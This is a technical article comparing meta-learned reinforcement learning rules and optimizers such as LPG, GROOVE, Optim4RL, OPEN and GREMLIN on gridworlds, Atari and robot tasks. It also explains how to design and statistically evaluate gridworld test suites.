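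The team then used LPG to train new agents on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The agents outscored humans on 14 games. LPG beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and settled too early on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge. Over the whole benchmark, it performed worse than A2C.

Two of the 57 Atari games were not strictly unseen, because Oh and colleagues chose the version of LPG and the agents' settings by their performance on Breakout and Boxing. For Atari they also trained a function of the state to predict π̂ and subtracted its prediction from π̂, which helped slightly. Counting games above the human score is a coarse measure, because a narrow win counts the same as a huge one.

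Oh and colleagues also meta-trained LPG on smaller sets of toy environments and counted the Atari games on which it beat humans. The count rose quickly with the number of environments, and they report that the delayed chains in particular improved transfer. That would make sense, because the chains test long reward delays and the gridworlds hardly do. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, the comparison covers only three training sets, which differ in both the number and the kind of environments. Replacing some gridworlds with chains while keeping the total fixed would show whether the chains caused the improvement.

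### GROOVE and algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues used MinAtar to compare training on random and hand-picked gridworlds, so that they could separate the effect of the number of worlds from the effect of their kind. Performance rose with the number of random worlds on all four games, significantly on three. The five hand-picked worlds did better than five random ones on three of the four games, and on Asterix they beat even the largest random set, which had 1,024 worlds. Both the number and the choice of training worlds therefore seem to matter for transfer.

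GROOVE keeps LPG's network and changes only the training worlds, which it chooses automatically. It favours worlds with high algorithmic regret, which is A2C's final return minus the learned rule's. A maze too hard for both A2C and the learned rule has a regret of 0, even if a perfect agent could get a high return there.

Algorithmic regret did significantly better on all four MinAtar games than a comparison with the perfect agent. Jackson and colleagues could test both because the best policy on a grid is easy to compute. The perfect agent's score shows the true room for improvement, but they suggest that it leaves out training time and therefore favours worlds that no learning method could master in the time allowed, like the maze where both A2C and LPG fail.

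PPO also worked less well than A2C as the method of comparison. It did worse in the gridworlds, especially the hard ones, so it was less useful for identifying hard worlds that LPG should be able to solve. Jackson and colleagues add that LPG can represent A2C's update but not PPO's clipping and repeated passes over the data, so LPG may learn nothing from a world that only PPO can solve.

On unseen random gridworlds, GROOVE and the original LPG did about equally well on the easier half, but LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many worlds as GROOVE did.

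On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. If the two methods were equally good and the games independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Jackson and colleagues meta-trained each method five times and trained one Atari agent per game with each resulting rule, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky meta-training run, as it could in many studies in this field.

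LPG and GROOVE trained only tabular agents during meta-training, so they had never trained a neural network before the team used them on Atari agents with convolutional layers and a 512-unit dense layer. It is surprising that they work at all, though Adam helps by scaling their gradients into steps of a sensible size.

GROOVE's advantage over LPG was less clear on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. GROOVE did better on two of four games, LPG did better on one, and they tied on the other. The team had chosen these four because A2C, which fails on most of Procgen, could learn them. On Atari too, both learned rules did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

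### Six gridworlds with different reward scales

Lan and colleagues meta-trained a single general-purpose version of Optim4RL on their six gridworlds. They multiplied the rewards by factors from 1 to 1,000 to prepare the optimizer for new tasks, whose gradients could be almost any size.

Multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the advantages and the policy's part of the gradient by c. Early in training, while the critic still predicts values near 0, the critic's part grows by about the same factor. Adam and RMSProp divide by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so c almost cancels out of their steps. Optim4RL's formula also contains a division, but its networks produce both the numerator and the denominator, so c cancels only if the networks have learned to cancel it. Meta-training them only on gradients around 0.001 does not ensure that they work for gradients around 1.

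The multiplier scales the rewards but not the entropy bonus, so the bonus becomes relatively weaker. With rewards a thousand times larger, the usual bonus weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 0.00001 with ordinary rewards, and the agent gets almost no encouragement to keep exploring. Lan and colleagues may have avoided the worst of this by giving the largest multiplier to a small, dense world, where exploration matters little. But big_sparse_short, where exploration matters more, has a multiplier of 100.

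Lan and colleagues meta-trained Optim4RL on the six worlds with A2C, then used it to train PPO agents on the Brax robots. The new tasks had continuous instead of discrete actions, and the learning algorithm and networks were also different. Lan and colleagues report that Optim4RL learned well, was competitive with Adam and RMSProp, and was far better than VeLO on Ant.

This is the best evidence that a few gridworlds are enough to train an optimizer that works on simulated robots, but it doesn't show which features of the worlds make the transfer possible. Lan and colleagues don't report training without the multipliers, without the sparse worlds or without the long ones. Each meta-training run takes a few GPU-hours, so leaving out one world at a time would be practical. If Optim4RL transferred just as well from small_dense_long alone, with several multipliers, then transfer would depend on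 the range of gradient sizes and not on the variety of horizons and densities.

The team also doesn't state which tasks it used to choose the final optimizer from 24 combinations of six meta-learning rates and four reset intervals. If it used the robot tasks, the test on them was partly a search for the version that transfers best.

### OPEN on new grids, new networks and Craftax

OPEN, the learned optimizer from *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, uses much more information than Optim4RL. For each parameter it receives:

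- the gradient, and six running averages of it over different lengths of time, each as a sign and a logarithm
- the parameter's current value
- how far training has progressed, both overall and within the current batch of data
- how deep in the network the parameter lies
- the *dormancy* of the neuron that the parameter feeds into

Dormancy compares a neuron's average activity with that of its layer:

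$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here h_i is the output of neuron i and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A typical neuron has a value near 1, and a ReLU neuron that has stopped responding has a value of 0.

A small recurrent network turns these inputs into three numbers, m, e and δ. The first two give the basic update, 0.001 · m · exp(0.001 · e). For the policy network, OPEN then adds random noise in proportion to δ. The noise helped in Deep Sea, and it can also revive an inactive neuron because it moves the weights even where the gradient is 0. Finally, OPEN subtracts the average update so the updates add up to 0. Without this step, parameters could grow until the calculation failed, especially in tasks with continuous actions.

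OPEN's meta-training also uses a longer horizon than Lan and colleagues' method. Lan and colleagues judge an optimizer by the loss after four updates, whereas Goldie, Lu and colleagues judge it by the agent's return at the end of a complete training run. Their evolution strategy tried 64 variants of OPEN in each round, and the final version comes from round 333. Each variant trained a PPO agent for 30 million steps in randomly sampled gridworlds, so the search used about 640 billion steps. The search took about seven GPU-days and would hardly be possible with a slower simulator.

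OPEN was compared with Adam on new worlds from the sampled distribution and on six worlds outside it: the three from Oh and colleagues and the three mazes. Every agent had two hidden layers of 16 units in meta-training, but in the tests the layers had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 units.

OPEN beat Adam in all six of these worlds at every network size, with 64 runs per combination. In every world except Dense, its lead was larger at some of the new sizes than at the size it had trained on. When training length varied instead of network size, OPEN lost to Adam only in Dense and one of the mazes, and only at the shortest length. OPEN tends to start slowly and catch up later, which puts it at a disadvantage in very short runs.

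The comparison somewhat favours OPEN. Goldie, Lu and colleagues tuned Adam once, for the sampled distribution and the 16-unit agents, and kept those settings for the other worlds and sizes. A different learning rate might suit a 128-unit network much better. The test shows that OPEN transfers more easily than one fixed set of Adam settings. It does not show that OPEN would beat an Adam tuned for each case, which a practitioner with a single task would probably use.

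The test on Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, compares OPEN with two versions of Adam. One uses the settings tuned on the gridworlds. For the other, the team tuned the learning rate on Craftax-Classic and took PPO settings that other researchers had tuned for the game. OPEN trained the agents without any adjustment, and each method had 32 runs of 30 million steps.

| | OPEN, from gridworlds | Adam, tuned on gridworlds | Adam, tuned on Craftax-Classic |
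|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | none to set | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Steps collected per batch | 20,480 | 20,480 | 4,096 |
| Optimizer updates in the whole run | about 47,000 | about 47,000 | about 234,000 |
| Average return | slightly below the best | clearly the lowest | the highest |

The first two columns show that OPEN transferred much better than Adam when both were fitted to the same gridworlds. In the third column, the tuned PPO settings give Adam five times as many updates and a learning rate five times as high, so OPEN came close to the best result with a fifth of the updates. Adam may have done badly with the gridworld settings mainly because it took few, small steps. A run with the gridworld PPO settings and an Adam learning rate tuned on Craftax-Classic would show how much of OPEN's lead comes from choosing a better step size.

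Craftax-Classic is also more like a gridworld than a robot control task is. The agent moves between cells in two dimensions and chooses from a list of actions, although the game has many more objects and goals. Goldie, Lu and colleagues trained OPEN directly on Ant, where it did about as well as hand-designed optimizers, but they didn't test the version trained in gridworlds on a robot control task.

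### Are robots too far from a grid?

A follow-up study, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did include robots. It compared several ways of producing a learned algorithm. One is to evolve a neural network, as was done for OPEN. Others are to train a second network to copy the evolved one, search for a formula that imitates it, or ask a language model to write new algorithms as code.

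They applied these methods to three kinds of algorithm in randomly sampled gridworlds: a replacement for PPO's clipping, a version of OPEN without memory, and a simpler optimizer that receives only the parameter, its gradient and the running averages. They then tested the results on ten tasks: four MinAtar games, four Brax robots (including Humanoid), Craftax-Classic and CartPole.

The results are in the supplement. The team calls many of the gaps, such as the one from gridworlds to Humanoid, "unrealistically far", which makes any conclusions questionable. The plots average over all ten tasks and divide each score by the evolved network's, so they rank the ways of producing an algorithm after gridworld training. They don't show separate results for the robots and the games, or whether any of the algorithms could compete with standard PPO and Adam.

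Goldie, Wang and colleagues meta-trained LPG in gridworlds and tested it on MinAtar. They then trained two networks to reproduce LPG's outputs on artificial inputs, without further experience in any environment. One network was the same size as LPG, and the other had layers half as wide. Both had a higher average score on MinAtar than the original, but the same-size copy's confidence interval overlapped with the original's.

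LPG has about 200,000 parameters and OPEN about 1,000. A copy that transfers better than its original suggests that the original had learned details of the gridworlds that don't help elsewhere, and that copying removed some of them. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single meta-training run of LPG.

Training on more complex tasks doesn't remove this problem. The study also took a version of OPEN that had trained on the four MinAtar games and tested it on the other tasks. An optimizer written by a language model, GPT o3-mini, did better than OPEN on those tasks, though it was nearly identical to Adam and its learning rate was tuned for each test task. The simple optimizer failed to learn even on Ant, the robot on which it had trained. A poor result after gridworld training may therefore be due as much to the optimizer's design as to the choice of training worlds.

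### From toy worlds to 103 games

Junhyuk Oh, the lead author of LPG, and a team at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Like LPG, DiscoRL learns a rule that sets targets for an agent's policy and predictions, but it learns the rule from complex games designed for people. The team used 57 Atari games to produce Disco57 and 103 games to produce Disco103, and found that the rule improved with more games and greater variety.

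The change of worlds came with a change of scale. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, collects the figures for DiscoRL. Meta-training for Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, about 320 times as many core-hours as LPG, on a newer type of chip. The number of steps grew much less:

| Method | Training worlds | Steps in meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| GREMLIN | 16 random games | 0.22 billion |
| LPG | 15 toy environments | about 10 billion |
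| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | about 34 billion |
| OPEN | sampled gridworlds | about 640 billion |

Most of DiscoRL's extra compute compared with LPG comes from using more compute per step, because its agents learn from images through large convolutional networks. Its agents also had much longer lifetimes, of 20 to 200 million steps compared with 1 to 30 million for LPG. DiscoRL introduced complex games, larger agents and longer lifetimes together, so its progress over LPG doesn't by itself show that gridworlds held LPG back.

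### Sixteen random games

GREMLIN tests a third source of training worlds, games generated by random neural networks. Gaspard otherwise kept the method of DiscoRL, which used human-designed games. The state of a game is a list of 32 numbers. At each step the agent chooses one of four actions, and a network with random weights computes the next state. Every episode lasts 128 steps, and the agent can observe how much time is left.

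The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{a_t \ne \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac12 f(s_{t+1})$$

The anchor is a fixed random strategy that assigns an action to every state, and the agent loses half a point whenever it chooses a different one. The function f, another random network, scores the next state between −1 and 1. The agent therefore gets informative feedback at every step, and imitating the anchor is often a good start even though doing so ignores later rewards.

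Many random games would be useless for training, so Gaspard trained two DQN-type agents on each candidate and kept a game only if both clearly beat the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions. The final sixteen came from the first 48 games to pass: the eight with the largest margins, four in which the agents also beat the anchor, and four picked at random.

After 224.8 million steps of meta-training, Gaspard froze the GREMLIN rule and used it to train new agents for 4 million steps per game. On the sixteen training games, GREMLIN closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of games. On four games that passed the same screening but were not used in meta-training, it closed 96%. It beat the untrained rule, whose network had its random initial weights, on every game.

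The six games designed for people were much harder. The returns are averages over five agents, and the last column gives the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that GREMLIN closed.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
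| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

The averages don't show the large differences between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five GREMLIN agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

Disco103 didn't beat DQN on most of these tasks either, and on Breakout it did barely better than the untrained rule. Gaspard's agents were small, received the game's memory or a short list of measurements instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps. DiscoRL's own agents were large and trained for at least 20 million. A rule can evidently do poorly with unfamiliar agents and training lengths as well as in unfamiliar worlds, so it matters that LPG and OPEN did well with new networks.

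Gaspard suggests that the training games may have contained too few cases that require long-horizon reasoning. Those games have dense reward and short episodes, whereas the human-designed tasks allow from 500 steps per episode in Acrobot to 27,000 in the Atari games, and some have sparser reward. In Acrobot, the agent has to swing a two-part arm back and forth to build momentum, and it loses a point at every step until the arm reaches a given height. After 500,000 training steps, GREMLIN's agents had almost never succeeded and averaged −499, compared with −88 for DQN. By 4 million steps, four of the five had learned to reach the goal.

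The late success in Acrobot suggests that a rule trained on dense rewards can cope with delayed success but takes much longer. The table only weakly supports this idea, because GREMLIN closed the largest share of the gap on Acrobot and did worst on Space Invaders, where shooting an enemy brings points almost at once. Gaspard also names too little meta-training as a possible cause, and GREMLIN's 0.22 billion steps are only about 2% of LPG's. A fair test of the training worlds would keep the rule, agents and number of steps the same. Gaspard proposes matched runs of this kind on unscreened random games and on simple procedurally generated tasks. A gridworld suite would suit the simple tasks, and adding delayed chains to one of two otherwise identical runs would test the long-horizon explanation directly.

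## How should a suite be built and run so that its results can be trusted?

Comparing two runs that differ in one setting shows its effect for only one combination of the others. A longer episode cap, for example, might hurt an optimizer in a big grid and make no difference in a small one. Testing every combination of settings, known as a *crossed design*, can catch such cases. With two levels each of cap, reward density and size, that takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. Lan and colleagues built six of the eight and left out the two that are small and sparse.

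### One failure in eight worlds

Suppose optimizer A matches Adam in seven worlds but earns only 40% of Adam's return in the big, dense world with a long cap, while optimizer B gets a little worse with each change to the world. Both optimizers and their scores are invented, and a score of 1.0 means the same return as Adam.

| World | Optimizer A | Optimizer B |
|---|---|---|
| small, sparse, short | 1.0 | 1.15 |
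| small, sparse, long | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| small, dense, short | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| big, sparse, short | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| small, dense, long | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| big, sparse, long | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| big, dense, short | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| big, dense, long | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The average effect of the cap is the mean score in the four long worlds minus the mean in the four short ones. For optimizer A this is

$$\frac{1.0+1.0+1.0+0.4}{4} - \frac{1.0+1.0+1.0+1.0}{4} = -0.15$$

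The average effects of size and density are also −0.15, because the one bad world is big and dense as well as long. Optimizer A does no worse with a longer cap in three of the four pairs of worlds, so it would be wrong to conclude from these averages that it loses a little whenever episodes get longer, grids get bigger or rewards get denser.

Optimizer B has the same three averages and the same overall mean, 0.925, and the description is correct for B. So you can't tell from the averages whether an optimizer has one severe fault or three mild ones.

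An *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of one dimension depends on another, can distinguish optimizers A and B. When the worlds go from small to big, A loses 0.30 in the dense worlds and nothing in the sparse ones, so its interaction between size and density is −0.30. B loses 0.15 in both, so its interaction is 0.

The failure is also easier to detect in the individual scores. If each score has a standard error of s, the average effect of the cap has a standard error of about 0.7s. Relative to its standard error, the shortfall of 0.6 in the one bad world is nearly three times as large as the average effect of −0.15.

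If eight worlds are checked separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For eight worlds, each confidence interval must then extend about 2.7 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 2.0.

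### What the two missing worlds hide

Without the small, sparse worlds, the effect of size can be estimated only from the dense worlds, and the effect of density only from the big worlds. For optimizer A, both estimates become −0.30, twice as large as with all eight worlds, although the optimizer hasn't changed.

The interaction between size and density disappears altogether. Call the missing score in the small, sparse, long world x. Among the long worlds, the interaction is

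$$(0.4 - 1.0) - (1.0 - x) = x - 1.6$$

If x is 1.0, the interaction is −0.6, and the optimizer fails only when a big grid and dense reward occur together. If x is 1.6, the interaction is 0, and a big grid and dense reward each lower the result by 0.6 on their own. The six results fit any value of x. A statistical model without this interaction assumes it is 0, and so predicts that optimizer A beats Adam by 60% in a world that nobody has run.

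The six worlds are enough to estimate how the cap interacts with size when reward is dense, and with density when the grid is big. The two missing worlds would add a third more runs, but they are small and take little compute.

A rebuilt suite could also keep the number of objects and the bad objects' respawn probability fixed, so that each label refers to a single change.

### Finding where performance breaks

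Testing a dimension at only two levels can show that performance changes between them, but not where. Five step caps, each about 1.8 times the one before, would be 50, 89, 158, 281 and 500 steps. Crossing five levels of all three dimensions would take 125 worlds, whereas running the eight corner worlds first and then exploring around a failure takes far fewer. For optimizer A, adding three intermediate levels along each dimension, starting from the big, dense, long world, would bring the total to 17 worlds. This plan could miss a fault that appears only at intermediate levels, but it would show whether the drop from 1.0 to 0.4 is gradual or sudden.

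*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) suggests testing more values of an algorithm's settings where performance changes sharply, and widening the range if the best value lies at its edge. Both rules also work for the settings of a gridworld.

Varying one factor at a time leaves interactions between factors untested. Goldie, Lu and colleagues varied network width and training length in separate experiments, so it is unknown whether a wide network would make OPEN fall further behind Adam in the shortest runs.

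### Keeping the agent the same

Lan and colleagues use a different type of network for each grid size, so any effect of size in their suite includes the effect of the network. A designer has three ways to deal with this, depending on the question:

- Using one network everywhere, with small rooms drawn inside a big picture, isolates the world. The risk is that the network suits one size better than the other.
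- Choosing the best network for each world shows how well an agent can do there, but it can't show what size does by itself.
- Running both networks in all eight worlds separates the two effects, at the price of 16 combinations.

The learning algorithm needs the same care, since a comparison between A2C in one place and PPO in another has the same problem.

How an algorithm handles the episode cap matters more in these suites than elsewhere, because the cap is one of the things under test. When an episode reaches its cap, the agent could still have gone on collecting reward, so the algorithm should use the critic's estimate for the last state instead of treating its future value as 0. Patterson and colleagues list treating it as 0 among the common errors in the field. An implementation with this error will make it up to ten times as often in the 50-step worlds as in the 500-step worlds, and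 the result will look like an effect of horizon.

They found a bug of this kind while trying to reproduce a well-known comparison of two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated running robot. DDPG's results differed between two versions of the software around the environment, only one of which had the bug.

Short caps can also make a task easier, since they end episodes in which the agent is stuck. In Mountain Car, a classic task where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with caps of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter caps gave much better average scores and much less variation between runs. In the gridworlds of Oh and Lan, the objects move at the start of each episode, so an agent stuck in a corner gets a new layout ten times as often with the short cap as with the long one. A designer can measure this effect by testing agents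 trained in short and long worlds in episodes of the same length.

### Putting returns on one scale

Agents trained with Optim4RL get a return of about 11 in small_dense_short and 32 in small_dense_long, so a plain average over the suite would give the long world about three times the weight of the short one. Researchers need to put returns on a common scale before averaging them, and many divide each return by Adam's return in the same world, as in the invented example.

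Averages of such ratios can mislead. Suppose a new optimizer scores 2 and Adam scores 1 in one world, and the scores are reversed in another. The new optimizer's scores relative to Adam's are 2.0 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Adam's scores relative to the new optimizer's are 0.5 and 2.0, which also average 1.25, so each optimizer appears to beat the other by 25%.

Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on four MinAtar games at once, scoring each candidate optimizer by dividing its return in each game by Adam's and averaging the four ratios. They acknowledge that this pushes the search towards games where Adam does badly. The resulting optimizer scored about twice as much as Adam in Asterix and slightly less in Freeway and Space Invaders, so the gain in one game outweighed the losses in two others.

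They then ranked the candidates by their average ratio. This makes the search insensitive to the overall scale of the scores, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the ratios have already been averaged. Ranking the candidates within each game and then averaging the ranks would prevent a huge lead in one game from counting for more than first place.

Ratios are also undefined or misleading when the reference score is 0 or close to it. In Deep Sea, an agent that always moves left earns exactly 0, so a ratio to its score is undefined. In a sparse gridworld, Adam might earn 0.05 and a new optimizer 0.10, which gives a ratio of 2.0 even though both failed.

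A scale with two fixed points avoids most of these problems:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

An agent's score is (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random), where R is its return, R_random is the return of an agent that acts at random, and R_best is the best possible return. If the best return in a world is 50 and a random agent earns 0, an agent trained with Adam that earns 5 scores 0.1, and one trained with a new optimizer that earns 10 scores 0.2. The new optimizer has a small lead of 0.1 on this scale, although the ratio of the two returns is 2.0.

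Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend this kind of scale for Procgen in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They found that dividing Procgen scores by PPO's produced a long tail of very high values, so the average depended heavily on a few games.

Small gridworlds suit the two-point scale because a program can calculate the best return exactly, as Jackson and colleagues did for their tabular worlds. This calculation isn't feasible for a big, dense world with up to 23 billion states. There, the reference could instead be the return of a hand-written agent that walks to the nearest good object and steps around the bad ones. A learned agent might then score above 1, which is fine as long as every optimizer is scored against the same reference.

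### Tuning once or in every world

An optimizer can look bad because its learning rate is wrong, and the best rate varies widely between environments. When Goldie and colleagues tuned Adam separately for each MinAtar game, the best learning rate ranged from 0.001 in Freeway to 0.01 in Breakout. For their gridworlds, they tuned a single rate for all the worlds together.

Tuning an optimizer in every world shows how it compares when an expert has time to adjust it, while tuning it once shows how it performs when someone applies it to a new problem without adjusting anything. Both protocols are valid, but a learned optimizer that beats Adam when tuned once might lose when tuning is done in every world.

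Using both protocols can help diagnose a failure. If optimizer A's score in the big, dense, long world rises from 0.4 to 1.0 with a different learning rate, it failed because it needed retuning. If the score stays near 0.4 at every rate, the problem is more likely to be how it computes its steps.

The search range must also be wide enough. For Craftax-Classic, Goldie and colleagues searched Adam learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.0005, and the highest rate was the best. The same was true in Breakout. Following the advice of Patterson and colleagues, both searches should have continued to higher rates. Tuned Adam already slightly outperformed OPEN on Craftax-Classic, and a wider search might have increased its lead.

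A larger search produces better scores even when all the settings are equally good, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck. Lan and colleagues searched seven meta-learning rates and four reset intervals for each learned optimizer in big_dense_long, or 28 settings. If all 28 were equally good, the best would still score about 2.0 standard errors above their true average. A baseline with only one setting would not get this advantage. The settings surely weren't equally good, so this only shows the direction of the bias.

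Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every method. To remove the effect of luck, they also describe choosing the best setting after a few runs of each, then rerunning it with new random seeds and reporting only the new results. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and changing it changes the agent's initial weights, its random actions and the layout of the world.

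The first stage of the two-stage procedure may pick a setting that isn't the best, and the many runs in the second stage then give a precise estimate for the wrong setting. To account for this uncertainty, a researcher can resample the first-stage runs many times, pick a winner each time, and report how much the winning score varies.

A reproduction of the SAC and DDPG comparison shows how much tuning can matter. DDPG did clearly worse than SAC in the original paper, but with tuned settings it was competitive and probably better, as long as neither algorithm began with a phase of random actions.

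### Ten runs or sixty-four

Lan and colleagues average 10 runs per task and report 90% confidence intervals. Goldie and colleagues use 64 runs per gridworld and report 95% intervals. With n runs whose results have a standard deviation of σ, the usual interval is

$$\text{mean} \pm t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t depends on n and the confidence level. For 10 runs at 90%, the interval extends 0.58σ either side of the mean, and for 64 runs at 95% it extends 0.25σ. The choice of 90% matters too, because it makes an interval about a fifth narrower than a 95% interval from the same 10 runs.

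This formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, but the results of learning agents often don't. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where the agent loses reward for stepping in puddles. About 5% of runs failed badly. The chance of seeing no failures in 10 runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and in their example all 10 runs went well. Four of the intervals they calculated from those runs missed the true average.

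This task required about 20 runs to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately. A diagnostic suite should expose an optimizer that ruins one run in 20, and 10 runs per world are too few for that. With 64 runs, the chance of missing such a failure completely is about 4%.

*Bootstrap* intervals don't assume that results follow a bell curve. They are unrelated to the bootstrapping that agents use to estimate values. A program draws 10 results at random from the 10 observed, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Resampling can't produce a failure that didn't occur in the original runs, which is why the intervals in the PuddleWorld example still missed the true average.

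To compute confidence intervals, Agarwal and colleagues pool the runs from all tasks and resample within each task separately, which they call stratified bootstrapping. They checked the method with 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. With 10 runs per game, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow. A suite of eight gridworlds has fewer tasks to pool, and pooling doesn't improve an interval for a single world.

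Smaller improvements also take more runs to detect. In the same study, 25 runs were needed to establish a 25% improvement by comparing median game scores, and 100 runs were needed for a 10% improvement.

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them, which means giving Adam and the new optimizer the same initial network and starting layouts, then analysing the difference in return within each pair. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate seeds for the agent and the environment, because two agents with different networks would otherwise draw different numbers of random values and end up in different worlds. Pairing may help less in the gridworlds of Oh and Lan, where the layouts diverge as soon as the agents collect different objects.

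### Averages that hide the failure

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* for summarising results across many tasks. It discards the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of all runs and averages the rest, so a few extreme scores can't dominate. Goldie and colleagues use it throughout.

The interquartile mean would be the wrong summary for optimizer A. It discards the lowest 20 of the 80 scores (10 runs in each of eight worlds), including all 10 from the big, dense, long world. The result is 1.0, which makes optimizer A look exactly as good as Adam.

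Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to using the interquartile mean for repeated runs in a single world. In nearly every environment they tested, DQN occasionally failed catastrophically, and in one grid with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off immediately. The interquartile mean would leave these agents out because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. They consider it most useful for collections of tasks in which some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

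Two other summaries in the 2021 study are better at showing a failure. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a target score. For optimizer A, it is 0.075 with a target of 1.0. A *performance profile* plots, for each score, the share of runs that exceed it. Optimizer A's profile would drop from 100% to 87.5% at a score of 0.4, showing that one run in eight goes badly. The reader would still need the eight separate results to see that the bad runs all come from the same world.

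### Repeating the meta-training

A learned optimizer adds another source of luck. Each meta-training run produces a different optimizer, and each optimizer then trains agents with different results. With k meta-training runs and n agents trained by each resulting optimizer, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{meta}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{kn}$$

In their gridworld tests, Goldie and colleagues train 64 agents (n = 64) with a single meta-trained optimizer (k = 1). If results varied as much between meta-training runs as between agents, with σ = 1 for both, the variance of the mean would be about 1.02, almost all of it from the single meta-training run. Training eight agents with each of eight separately meta-trained optimizers would reduce it to 0.14 with the same number of agents. The 64 runs show how reliably one particular optimizer works, but not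 whether the same meta-training procedure would produce a good optimizer again.

The team explains that more meta-training runs would have taken too much compute. They could repeat the runs only in their tests on the shortened Breakout, where meta-training each of the 119 optimizers took about an hour on one GPU.

Jackson and colleagues' version of LPG's meta-training takes three hours on a single V100, a GPU from 2017, compared with 24 hours on a 16-core TPU for the original. Five repetitions take 15 GPU-hours. The comparison isn't exact, because their agents are all tabular and some of the original ones were neural networks.

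### What a full test costs

The speed comes mainly from running the environment on the same chip as the agent. Older software runs the environment on CPUs and sends every observation to the GPU and every action back. Jackson and colleagues wrote both the environment and the agent in JAX, a Google library that compiles numerical programs for GPUs, so one chip can run many gridworlds in parallel. XLand-MiniGrid and NAVIX, two newer libraries, use the same approach for MiniGrid-style worlds.

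OPEN's meta-training ran 640 billion steps in seven GPU-days, or roughly a million steps per second on each GPU, including the time the agents spent learning. LPG's ran 10 billion steps in 24 hours, or about 116,000 per second on the whole TPU, but it also had to backpropagate through the agents' updates.

At a million steps per second, one GPU could run a careful version of the crossed suite in less than a day:

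| Stage | Runs | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning: 8 worlds, 2 optimizers, 6 learning rates, 10 seeds | 960 | 29 billion | 8 hours |
| Final test: 8 worlds, 2 optimizers, 64 new seeds | 1,024 | 31 billion | 8.5 hours |

The estimate assumes 30 million steps per run and agents as small as OPEN's, with two layers of 16 units. The convolutional networks that Lan and colleagues use in their big worlds would be slower. Even so, the suite would take far less compute than Atari, where five runs on each of some 50 games take more than 1,000 GPU-days, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

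Learned optimizers also take longer per step. Goldie and colleagues report that on MinAtar and Ant, training took 30% to 64% longer with OPEN than with Adam, and 74% to 155% longer with VeLO. A comparison at an equal number of steps doesn't account for this, and giving Adam the same training time might change which optimizer wins.

Patterson and colleagues argue that a team without the compute for a sound experiment should ask a smaller question rather than run the same experiment with too few seeds. In a gridworld suite, that could mean dropping a dimension. Four worlds with the same cap, one for each combination of the two sizes and two densities, would show whether size and density interact. They would also take fewer runs than the six published worlds, which can't show this.
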